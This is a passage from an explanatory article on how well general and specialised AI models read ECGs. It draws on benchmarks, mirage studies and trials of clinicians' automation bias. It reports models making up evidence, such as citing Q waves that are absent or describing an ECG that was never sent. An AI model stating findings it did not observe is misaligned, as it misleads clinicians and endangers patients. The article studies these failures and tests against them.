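where p is the stated probability of a blocked artery and y is 1 if there was one and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a model is always 95% confident. It scores 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one. If it is right 55.6% of the time, as Gemini's majority answers were, its average is 0.40. Gemini's actual score was also 0.40. It would have scored better by admitting that it had no idea. ChatGPT scored 0.23, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

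### How the choice of ECGs affects the score

In some studies, a chatbot does as well as doctors. *Task specific versus general purpose AI models* (2025) found that ECG Reader-GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for ECGs, was about as accurate as experienced emergency specialists. The test was 50 multiple-choice questions from a reference textbook, according to Burger's summary of what appears to be the same study. Textbook ECGs are usually clear examples of one condition, and the answer options show the reader what to look for. The textbook and its answers may also be in the model's training data.

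Soubh and colleagues sorted 70 ECGs by difficulty, and every general model scored lower on the intermediate group than on the easy one, and lower still on the hard one. ChatGPT-5 answered 60.6% of the questions correctly in the hard group, compared with 78.3% overall. The ECGs came from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward, so they weren't selected for clarity, but such a ward sees many more abnormal ECGs than a family doctor's practice.

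Measured accuracy also depends on where the correct answers come from. Angiography doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the ECG, so software can prove more accurate than the doctors it is compared with. When experts decide the correct answers, as in Göttingen, any disagreement with them counts as a mistake. This is reasonable for interval lengths, which anyone can remeasure, but less reliable for ST changes, where the two cardiologists agreed least often, though still on 94% of the ECGs.

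### The models people use now

No published study appears to have tested the general models current in December 2026, such as the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5, on ECGs. All the figures above are for earlier models, the newest from spring 2026. Even Agarwal and colleagues, whose LEAP-LLM paper came out in November, compared their model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

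The earlier results are a poor guide to how the new models would do. On the same 234 patients, accuracy rose from 55.9% with GPT-4o to 69.9% with GPT-5, but on the 1,488 Chinese ECGs with a grid, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both had an AUC of 0.53. General models have improved quickly at many other tasks, and a new one may read ECGs much better than these did. A hospital would need to test it on recent, unpublished ECGs from its own patients, with several attempts at each, before relying on it.

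## Whether the answer comes from the trace

A model can name the right diagnosis without finding it in the ECG. If the question mentions crushing chest pain, a model that ignores the ECG and answers "heart attack" will often be right. It will be wrong about patients whose ECG points to something else, and those patients gain most from having an ECG. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model used the ECG, so researchers have to check the evidence it cites, or remove the ECG and see whether the answer changes.

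Grading a model's written report with another language model doesn't solve the problem. Oh and colleagues object that the grader checks the report against a reference text, often also written by a language model, and not against the ECG. A report can therefore get a good grade for listing findings that usually accompany the diagnosis, even if this patient doesn't have them.

### An examination in steps

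Oh and colleagues published ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark in March 2026 to test the reasoning itself. They drew 3,084 cases from PTB-XL and 3,359 from MIMIC, covering 17 diagnoses that include heart block, extra beats, thickened ventricles and heart attacks. The model first answers yes or no to a question such as "Does this ECG suggest the presence of first-degree AV block?" Whatever it answers, it then goes through four steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires:

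1. It chooses the criterion to check.
2. It decides whether the patient's ECG meets that criterion.
3. It points to the evidence, by choosing the leads, the stretch of time or the range of the measurement.
4. It decides whether the diagnosis is now certain, ruled out, or in need of further findings.

Complete left bundle branch block takes four rounds of these steps. In this condition, the pathway that carries the impulse to the left ventricle fails, so the impulse spreads slowly through the muscle instead. This widens the QRS complex and changes its shape. A Q wave is a dip at the start of the complex, the R wave is the upward spike, and an S wave is a dip after the spike.

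| Finding to confirm | Evidence to point to | Correct decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The QRS complex lasts too long | A stretch of time, and a range for the duration | Further findings required |
| S waves dominate in V1 and V2 | A stretch of time | Further findings required |
| The complex points up, with no Q wave, in the leads facing the left side of the heart | Leads, and a stretch of time | Further findings required |
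| The R wave has a notch in those leads | Leads, and a stretch of time | Yes |

The model chooses the duration from five ranges, from 120–130 ms to above 160 ms. If the QRS complex lasts 146 ms, the right choice is 140–150 ms. The four rounds contain 19 questions, and the model completes the chain only if it gets every one right. A reader who answers each question correctly 90% of the time would complete only about 14% of chains this long (0.9¹⁹). Most chains are shorter, with an average of about 11 questions.

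Oh and colleagues also measure progress, the number of steps out of four that a model completes on each finding before its first mistake. For example, a model scores 2.5 if it picks the right criterion (1), correctly reports a long QRS complex (1) and finds it in the trace (½), but chooses the wrong range. The researchers then give the model the correct answers for that finding and move on to the next.

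### Right diagnoses with the wrong evidence

The table gives results on the PTB-XL cases. In the last column, the model received all the correct findings in writing and only had to make the final decision.

| Model | First diagnosis correct | Chains completed | Progress, of 4 | Correct when given the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 6.4% | 1.79 | 22.6% |
| GEM | 84.4% | 4.4% | 1.34 | 67.3% |
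| PULSE | 81.4% | 3.9% | 1.24 | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 1.99 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 2.08 | 92.0% |
| Hulu-Med, 32 billion parameters | 57.1% | 2.9% | 1.62 | 99.3% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 55.2% | 1.2% | 1.52 | 78.2% |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2% | 0.7% | 0.18 | 37.1% |
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters | 51.4% | 0.6% | 0.80 | 32.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0.92 | 84.4% |
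| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.2% | 0.32 | 33.7% |

No model completed more than about 7% of the chains. Under a rule that allows a wrong decision in the early rounds, the best score was only 11.3%.

Two physicians, a general practitioner and a specialist in internal medicine, answered the same questions about 73 of these cases. They completed 56% and 71% of the chains, while GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash completed 3% to 8%. The physicians worked from plotted ECGs, so the plots contained enough information to complete most of the chains. On the first diagnosis, ECG-R1 was nearly as accurate as the physicians, at 84.9% compared with 86.3% for each of them, so a study that measured only the diagnosis would have missed the difference in the rest of the chain.

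The gap opens when the reader has to point to the evidence:

| Type of question | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion to check | 60.4% | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the finding is present | 63.7% | 73.1% | 61.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Which leads show it | 48.8% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| When it occurs | 27.5% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 100% | 99.4% |
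| What it measures | 26.2% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 100% |
| What to decide | 33.0% | 35.7% | 67.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

Guessing among the five measurement ranges would score 20%, so ECG-R1 did little better than chance. The share of completed chains fell slightly further when models wrote their own times and values instead of choosing from a list, so the multiple-choice format didn't cause the low scores.

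MedGemma's first diagnoses were no better than chance. Of the 3,084 PTB-XL cases, 1,707 don't have the diagnosis in question, so answering "no" every time would score 55.4%. None of the three MedGemma versions beat that, and the newest did worst. On the MIMIC cases, answering "no" every time would score 50.7%, and the three versions scored between 47.7% and 50.9%. MedGemma's developers didn't train it on any ECG collection, and one would expect these results from an input that it accepts but doesn't support.

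General medical models did much better when given the findings in writing. Hulu-Med's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 99.3%, and MedGemma 1.5's from 43.1% to 84.4%. This is an easy task because the written findings lead almost directly to the diagnosis. Still, the improvement supports the design in which dedicated software reads the ECG and the language model works from the result.

ECG-R1's score instead fell from 85.9% to 22.6%, because it kept answering that it needed further findings when it already had them all. When it could answer only "yes" or "no", it was right about 90% of the time. Oh and colleagues attribute the mistaken requests for more findings to training on a narrow range of instructions. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge, but a doctor could run into the same problem when asking such a model questions in a form unlike those in its training.

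The benchmark leaves out noisy recordings and borderline measurements, such as a PR interval of 205 ms, which makes it easier than clinical practice. It is also stricter in one way, because an experienced doctor may diagnose from one decisive finding and skip the rest. The reference answers come from software, which Oh and colleagues first tested on expert-marked ECGs, counting a wave boundary as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's mark. That tolerance is most of the length of a normal PR interval, so the software's near-perfect scores don't prove that it measures intervals well. The physicians' answers are better evidence, because they chose the same measurement ranges as the software 93% to 100% of the time.

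### Taking the ECG away

Oh and colleagues then repeated the test on three models, once with no ECG and once with an ECG from a patient with a different diagnosis. The results on PTB-XL were as follows.

| Model | ECG supplied | First diagnosis correct | Chains completed | Progress, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Correct | 84.4% | 4.4% | 1.34 |
| GEM | None | 55.4% | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| GEM | Another patient's | 54.9% | 1.8% | 0.99 |
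| ECG-R1 | Correct | 85.9% | 6.4% | 1.79 |
| ECG-R1 | None | 50.1% | 0.4% | 1.51 |
| ECG-R1 | Another patient's | 54.2% | 3.4% | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Correct | 63.7% | 6.8% | 2.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 55.1% | 2.5% | 1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Another patient's | 55.5% | 5.4% | 1.85 |

The models do use the ECG for the first diagnosis. When given the correct ECG, ECG-R1 gained about 36 percentage points and GEM gained 29, but Gemini gained only 9.

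Without an ECG, GEM gets exactly the score a model would get by answering "no" every time, and the same is true on the MIMIC cases. GEM probably did answer "no" every time. If so, it would give the same answer for a missing ECG as for a healthy one.

The models' progress through the steps depended little on the ECG. Across both collections, they made 72% to 91% as much progress with the wrong ECG or none as they did with the right one. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models form a general impression from the trace and then can't locate the details that would justify it. Some progress is expected without the right ECG, because one of the four points is for choosing the right criterion, which takes only medical knowledge. It is harder to explain why Gemini completed 5.4% of the chains with another patient's ECG, close to the 6.8% it completed with the right one.

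These results can't settle whether waveforms make a model's reasoning more faithful to the trace. The only model that Oh and colleagues say received the signal as numbers is OpenTSLM, which has only 3 billion parameters. GEM and ECG-R1 can take both images and waveforms, but the benchmark's appendix doesn't mention a waveform for either. The researchers found that the smallest models often gave irrelevant or repetitive replies, so OpenTSLM may have failed because of the long conversation, not the signal.

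### Checking claims with code

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, compared waveform models with general ones more directly. It split a model's explanation into perception and deduction. If a model writes that the beats are irregular and the patient therefore has atrial fibrillation, its perception is correct if the beats are irregular, and its deduction is correct if irregular beats point to atrial fibrillation.

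To check perception, a language model breaks the explanation into separate claims and writes a short program to test each one on the raw voltages. Separate software marks the start and end of every wave, so the program can test how much the time between beats varies.

Xu and colleagues tried the checker on 1,000 ECGs with cardiologists' notes. It confirmed 83% of the claims, and every claim in 67% of the notes. They then reversed the notes' wording, changing "wide" to "narrow" or "elevation" to "depression", and 12% of the false notes still passed in full. Physicians reviewed a sample of the failed claims and traced 63% of the failures to the software that marks the waves. In 17%, the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

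To score deduction, the researchers removed the diagnosis from each explanation and searched a database of diagnostic criteria for the five entries closest in meaning. The score is the share of those entries that belong to the patient's actual diagnosis. Criteria that three physicians wrote scored about 0.76.

The table shows the share of explanations in which the checker confirmed every claim, on four sets of questions, followed by the range of deduction scores.

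| Model and input | Hospital diagnoses | ECG-QA diagnoses | Rhythm | Wave shape | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM, waveform | 7% | 7% | 9% | 30% | 0.07–0.21 |
| QoQ-Med, waveform | 3% | 0% | 25% | 3% | 0.08–0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, raw numbers | 9% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.09–0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 4% | 5% | 3% | 6% | 0.20–0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 15% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 0.27–0.48 |

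The waveform models had the two best perception scores, QoQ-Med on rhythm and OpenTSLM on wave shape. On the other two sets, neither scored above 7%, while Gemini reached 15% and 16% with plots. So a waveform encoder can help a model describe the signal accurately, but these two did so only for some kinds of question.

Claude and Gemini were better at deduction than OpenTSLM. In one case, OpenTSLM correctly reported inverted T waves but didn't connect them with a thickened left ventricle. Model size may explain this better than the type of input, because OpenTSLM is far smaller than the general models and was trained on far less medical text.

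Claude named the right diagnosis 20% to 22% of the time with plots, compared with 14% to 18% with the raw numbers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data for general models rarely includes long lists of voltages. Someone using a general assistant is therefore probably better off sending a plot than pasting in the file's contents.

The perception scores understate how often Gemini's individual claims were correct, because one false claim fails the whole explanation. When claims were checked one at a time, 63% to 67% of Gemini's were confirmed, so about a third of what it reported wasn't in the signal. If an explanation makes five claims and each has a 65% chance of being true, it has only a 12% chance of being entirely true. The check confirmed 16% of Gemini's explanations, but it also passed 12% of deliberately false notes, so a few of the confirmed explanations may be checker errors.

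Some of these false claims support correct diagnoses. Claude correctly identified a heart attack in one patient, but justified it with deep Q waves that the ECG doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues think it reached the diagnosis first and then made up the evidence. Across the models and tasks, accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (0.70) and only weakly with perception (0.18). A doctor who checks only whether the explanation makes medical sense would miss the false claim about Q waves, because deep Q waves are a genuine sign of a heart attack.

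### Describing an ECG that nobody sent

In these tests, the models had usually received the ECG they misread. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study also from March, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. They call a confident description of an absent image a mirage. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model adds a false detail to something it did receive.

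The team wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", across 20 categories. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting each one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* reports rates of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

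Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. A developer might well add such an instruction to make a medical assistant more careful.

In the ECG test, researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that the message had one attachment, when it had none, and asked it to describe the ECG and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times. Some answers were "normal" and some gave no diagnosis, but many more named a disease, and STEMI was among the most frequent. Diagnoses for nonexistent X-rays, brain scans, pathology slides and skin photographs also leaned towards disease.

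Telling the model that an attachment exists makes a mirage more likely, so this test doesn't measure how often Gemini would invent an ECG in ordinary use. Asadi and colleagues found that models notice a missing image more often in the companies' own apps than through the programming interface that developers use, but this advantage disappeared when they mentioned an attachment in the apps too. A failed upload could have the same effect if the software reports an attachment that never reached the model, and the user would then see a fluent reading and no error message.

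Mirages are also hard to spot when a model tends to report heart attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro called nearly every ECG in the Pakistani collection a definite heart attack, whether or not the patient had one. Such a model would give much the same answer whether the upload worked or failed.

The Stanford team also measured how much medical and general image tests depend on the images. Without the images, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The researchers then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions. Using only clues in the wording and patterns in the answers, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

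Oh and colleagues' questions didn't have this weakness, since accuracy fell to about chance when they removed the ECG. Their yes-or-no questions contain no patient history, and about half the answers are "yes". ECG tests that include a case description or a list of options may be much easier to guess, so their results need to be compared with the model's score without the ECG. That score can come out too low if researchers tell the model the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues did this than when they left the image out without saying so.

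A model can learn to detect a missing ECG. When Selivanov and colleagues gave ECG-LLM no waveform, it output a request for the trace instead of a diagnosis. When they replaced the waveform with random noise, its output stopped making clinical sense. These results are encouraging, but they come from a qualitative check with no reported failure rate. Noise is also an easy case, because any user would notice an incoherent answer, but a real ECG from the wrong patient would produce a sensible one.

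### Newer models and attempted fixes

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the Stanford paper "damning". Other researchers have since confirmed the effect. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models, using 19,004 samples. The samples included unrelated, blank and noisy images, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Stanford's.

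More recent models seem better at detecting that something is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, covers prompts that refer to absent attachments or leave a placeholder unfilled. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts weren't specifically medical, so the rate for a missing ECG could differ.

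Models can more easily notice that an image is missing than use one they are given. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), researchers erased the abnormality from colonoscopy images, brain scans and chest X-rays, then asked the same question again. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, sometimes still reported the lesion. The study didn't include ECGs.

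Researchers have proposed three kinds of fix. One, from Miah and colleagues, is a filter that uses a separate image encoder to measure how well the picture matches the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. The filter alone cut the mirage rate to 7.5%, and a combination of methods cut it to about 6%. The filter should catch a blank page or a holiday photograph, but probably not another patient's ECG, because that would still match a question about an ECG.

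*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a way to train the model itself to refuse. Across ten base models, the training lowered the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18%. It eliminated mirages on blank images, but some remained when the model received the wrong image of the right type, as it would if someone uploaded the wrong patient's ECG. The trained models also refused some valid images, and an unnecessary refusal wastes time in an emergency.

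The Stanford team's remedy is to run the model again without the image and compare the answers. If they hardly differ, the system treats the reading as ungrounded. In a companion study of cardiac models, Asadi and colleagues report that this and similar checks reduced the mirage rate to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy. The method needs at least one extra run per question, which adds little work for one ECG. But a correct reading of "normal" could also match the model's answer without the ECG, so the system needs more than this comparison to avoid discarding good answers.

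### Tests that would settle it

A single answer can't show whether a model used the trace. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that, for images in general, a model can write the same sentence whether or not it used the picture. Developers therefore need to ask the same question with different inputs and compare the answers. They need to test the finished product this way, because its prompts, upload system and safeguards can all change the result.

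The simplest comparison removes the ECG. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, sorts the results into four groups. Suppose an assistant answers 100 ECG questions with these results:

| | Right without the ECG | Wrong without the ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the ECG | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong with the ECG | 5 | 25 |

The assistant's accuracy is 70% with the ECG and 55% without it. Adding the ECG changed 20 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The 50 answers that were right both times are ambiguous, because the assistant may have read those ECGs correctly or repeated its guess.

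Swapping the ECG helps show whether an answer comes from the trace. The tester keeps the question but substitutes a trace with a different correct answer. If the assistant is reading the trace rather than guessing from the question, its answer should change. *ModaLens* (2026) did this with 427 medical images. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points overall, but by 65 points on questions about disease and not at all on questions about anatomy. An ECG test should likewise report results for rhythm, intervals and ST changes separately, because a model could use the trace for one and ignore it for another.

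The most precise test changes only one feature of the recording. This is easier with an ECG than with an X-ray, since a program can lower the ST segment by 0.2 mV in three leads and plot the result. If the assistant still reports ST elevation in those leads, it didn't get the finding from the trace. A cardiologist should check that the edited ECG looks natural, because an odd step in the line could reveal the edit.

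The explanations should be tested in the same way as the diagnoses. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 72% to 55%, and its reasoning score fell further, from 70.5 to 41. For ECGs, software like Xu and colleagues' could check each stated finding against the waveform.

Random variation complicates all these comparisons. In the study of blocked arteries, two ChatGPT 5.2 answers about the same ECG would disagree roughly a quarter of the time. If such a model changed its answer after 30% of ECG swaps, only about 5 percentage points could be due to the new trace. Testers therefore need to submit each original ECG more than once to see how often the answer changes when the ECG stays the same.

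No developer of a general assistant appears to have published results like these for ECGs. They would not be expensive to produce. PTB-XL supplies thousands of public waveforms. These may be in the models' training data, but a hospital could use a few hundred of its own recordings instead.

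## What the gap does to people who rely on the assistant

An assistant can be accurate on chest X-rays and still make care worse if its users come to trust it with ECGs too. Suppose a clinician at a small walk-in clinic has used one for six months to check X-rays, and it has found two cases of pneumonia that she missed. Her next patient is a 58-year-old man who has had pressure in his chest for two hours. His X-ray is clear. His ECG shows slight ST elevation in the leads that cover the lower wall of the heart, which can be an early sign of a blocked artery. She isn't sure how to read the ECG, so she uploads a photo of the printout to the assistant.

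### What the clinician does next

If the assistant tells a clinician that it can't read ECGs and gives her the number of the cardiologist on call, she knows that nobody has interpreted the trace yet. She sends it to the cardiologist and loses perhaps a minute. A refusal without a referral would leave her with only her own doubtful reading, but wouldn't make her more confident in it.

If the assistant correctly reports signs of a heart attack on an ECG, the user calls an ambulance and the patient gets treatment sooner. The user also concludes that the assistant can read ECGs, although its developer never tested that, and will probably believe it more readily next time. One correct answer is weak evidence that it can, because a chatbot that calls nearly every ECG a heart attack, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in one study, would also have been right about this patient.

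Suppose the assistant fluently but wrongly tells a doctor that a patient's heart rhythm is normal and there is no sign of a heart attack. The doctor may keep the patient for another blood test in three hours instead of calling an ambulance, while heart muscle dies. The opposite mistake could lead to an unnecessary invasive test for a patient with healthy arteries. The doctor may also feel some pressure to go along with the answer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI run a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

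The ECG may also never reach the assistant. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that OpenEvidence, whose assistant answers clinicians' questions, now offers US practices a free version that connects to patients' charts. The company says that more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, already draw on the chart. If a chart contains the notes, blood tests and X-ray report but the ECG is on paper, the assistant can give advice that seems complete but doesn't take the ECG into account.

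The HEART score, which many emergency departments use for chest pain, shows how much this gap can matter. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the history, the ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, and many hospitals then consider sending the patient home. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which researchers had ChatGPT calculate this score from doctors' notes. The table applies the score to the patient at the clinic, whose troponin is still normal after two hours.

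| Part of the score | ECG missing and counted as 0 | ECG included |
|---|---|---|
| History, moderately suspicious | 1 | 1 |
| ECG, clear ST changes | 0 | 2 |
| Age 58 | 1 | 1 |
| One risk factor, high blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Troponin, normal | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3, low risk | 5, moderate risk |

A doctor who recognised ST elevation on a patient's ECG might send the patient for treatment without calculating a risk score. An assistant that cannot read the ECG may take every number in its answer correctly from the chart, and the patient may still go home with a blocked artery. This error is harder to notice than a misread ECG because the answer contains no statement about the ECG for the clinician to check.

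### Wrong readings from older ECG software

Researchers studied how wrong computer readings of ECGs affect doctors long before chatbots existed. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003), residents read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. A correct interpretation raised the share of findings they got right from 53.1% to 68.1%. A wrong one lowered it from 56.7% to 48.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But the residents made the same mistake as the computer 67.7% of the time when they saw its interpretation, compared with 34.6% when they didn't.

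A wrong computer reading can change the treatment even if the doctor reads the ECG correctly. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case and an ECG, with or without an erroneous computer reading. The error had no effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could differ for other ECGs. Still, the result suggests that requiring a physician to check every computer reading may not keep errors from affecting treatment.

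Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reviewed 2,298 ECGs that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation and found that 442 of the labels were wrong, affecting 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Doctors gave 39 patients inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and drugs for abnormal rhythms, and ordered unnecessary tests for 90.

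Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, which reproduces that study's abstract, also describes the opposite mistake. The software reported a normal rhythm, the doctor who checked it agreed, and a later recording showed atrial fibrillation. The blog advises doctors to read the ECG before looking at the computer's answer, then to check that answer in case it includes something they missed.

### Wrong answers from newer AI

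The clinician at the walk-in clinic trusts the assistant because it has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A good product would be wrong far less often, but the radiologists had only ten correct answers on which to base their trust.

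Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

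In one of the planted errors, according to *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026), the chatbot justified a wrong diagnosis with an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in muscle, that nobody had given the doctors. This error resembles the ECG findings that general models invented in tests. Doctors with access to flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, these doctors scored an average of about 23 points lower on each.

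*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) concludes that the AI training made no difference, but every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show this. The paper also describes a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in GPT-4o's medical information and did no better when the stakes were higher.

In ordinary care the effect may be weaker. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps prepare patients to see a specialist. To check whether doctors were copying its assessments, the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with the notes of those who didn't, and found no significant difference. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about everyday use, but nobody planted errors, so the trial shows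 little about what doctors do with a confident wrong answer. A rare copied mistake would also be hard to see in an average over many notes.

### When the doctor and the chatbot make the same mistake

A second opinion from a chatbot may not expose a doctor's mistakes. Seugling summarises a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. The paper appears to be the review by W. Michael Brode that Bihorac discusses. That review recommends that doctors form their own assessment before consulting AI.

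Errors can add up when the chatbot repeats what the doctor tells it. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 US doctors in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor did. The AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it answered first.

Suppose a doctor is right 69% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a chatbot 70%, and their errors are independent. They are both right 48.3% of the time and both wrong 9.3%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (48.3 / 57.6). If the chatbot instead repeats the doctor's answer, they always agree but are still right only 69% of the time, so their agreement adds confidence without adding accuracy. The clinician at the walk-in clinic would therefore do better to upload the ECG without mentioning that she suspects a strained muscle.

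Forming an opinion before consulting the AI may not be enough to protect against its errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians diagnosed recorded heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. The physicians' accuracy fell along with the AI's, even when they had to record their own answer first. Their self-confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Heart sounds, like ECGs, are a physiological signal, so the experiment is close to the situation at the clinic.

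### What happens to consumers

Consumers usually have no trained reader to check the answer. In January 2026, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from an Apple Watch and asked for a simple score (*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). ChatGPT gave his heart health an F, then a D after he connected his medical records. His doctor told him his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the grade "baseless".

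Much of the grade came from the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he got a new watch. ChatGPT treated these figures as reliable facts about his heart. It had the watch's summaries, but the task required knowing how the watch produced them.

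When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade ranged from F to B. It sometimes lost track of his age and sex or left out recent blood tests. Claude's grades ranged from C to B−. Both companies said that their products don't diagnose, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings. Fowler tested an early version of OpenAI's service, open only to people on a waiting list, so the current version may do better. OpenAI launched the wider service in July, when CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reported that hundreds of millions of people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

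The documented harm in this case was that Fowler was frightened and messaged a doctor. The OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, refers to "potential health risks" and doesn't describe an injury. Topol also worried that a good grade could falsely reassure someone who is ill, which is plausible but didn't happen to Fowler.

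*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) discusses NOHARM, a study that tested chatbots on 100 clinical cases against a benchmark from 29 physicians. The share of answers with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The cases were tests, and no patient acted on the answers. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Bogun and colleagues traces wrong ECG readings to the treatment of real patients, and those readings came from conventional software. It remains plausible that a patient could die because a chatbot misread an ECG, and the trials of doctors make this more plausible.

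### Who could gain from an imperfect reader

Doctors also make many mistakes when they read ECGs alone. In a review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, summarised on the EMOttawa Blog (2021), medical students read ECGs correctly 42% of the time, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and doctors training in cardiology 75%. An assistant that is right 60% of the time would be a poor adviser to a cardiologist but could help a student.

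Many people who consult AI are in the student's position, at least on the question they are asking. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study of about 271 million questions that US clinicians asked OpenEvidence. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Relative to their numbers, doctors within ten years of graduation used the service most.

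An assistant that could read ECGs might help most in a remote clinic where nobody else can, since even a mediocre reading could get some patients to hospital who would otherwise stay at home. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* also saw possible benefits for colleagues with less experience in cardiology, but were cautious about whether everyday practice would bear this out.

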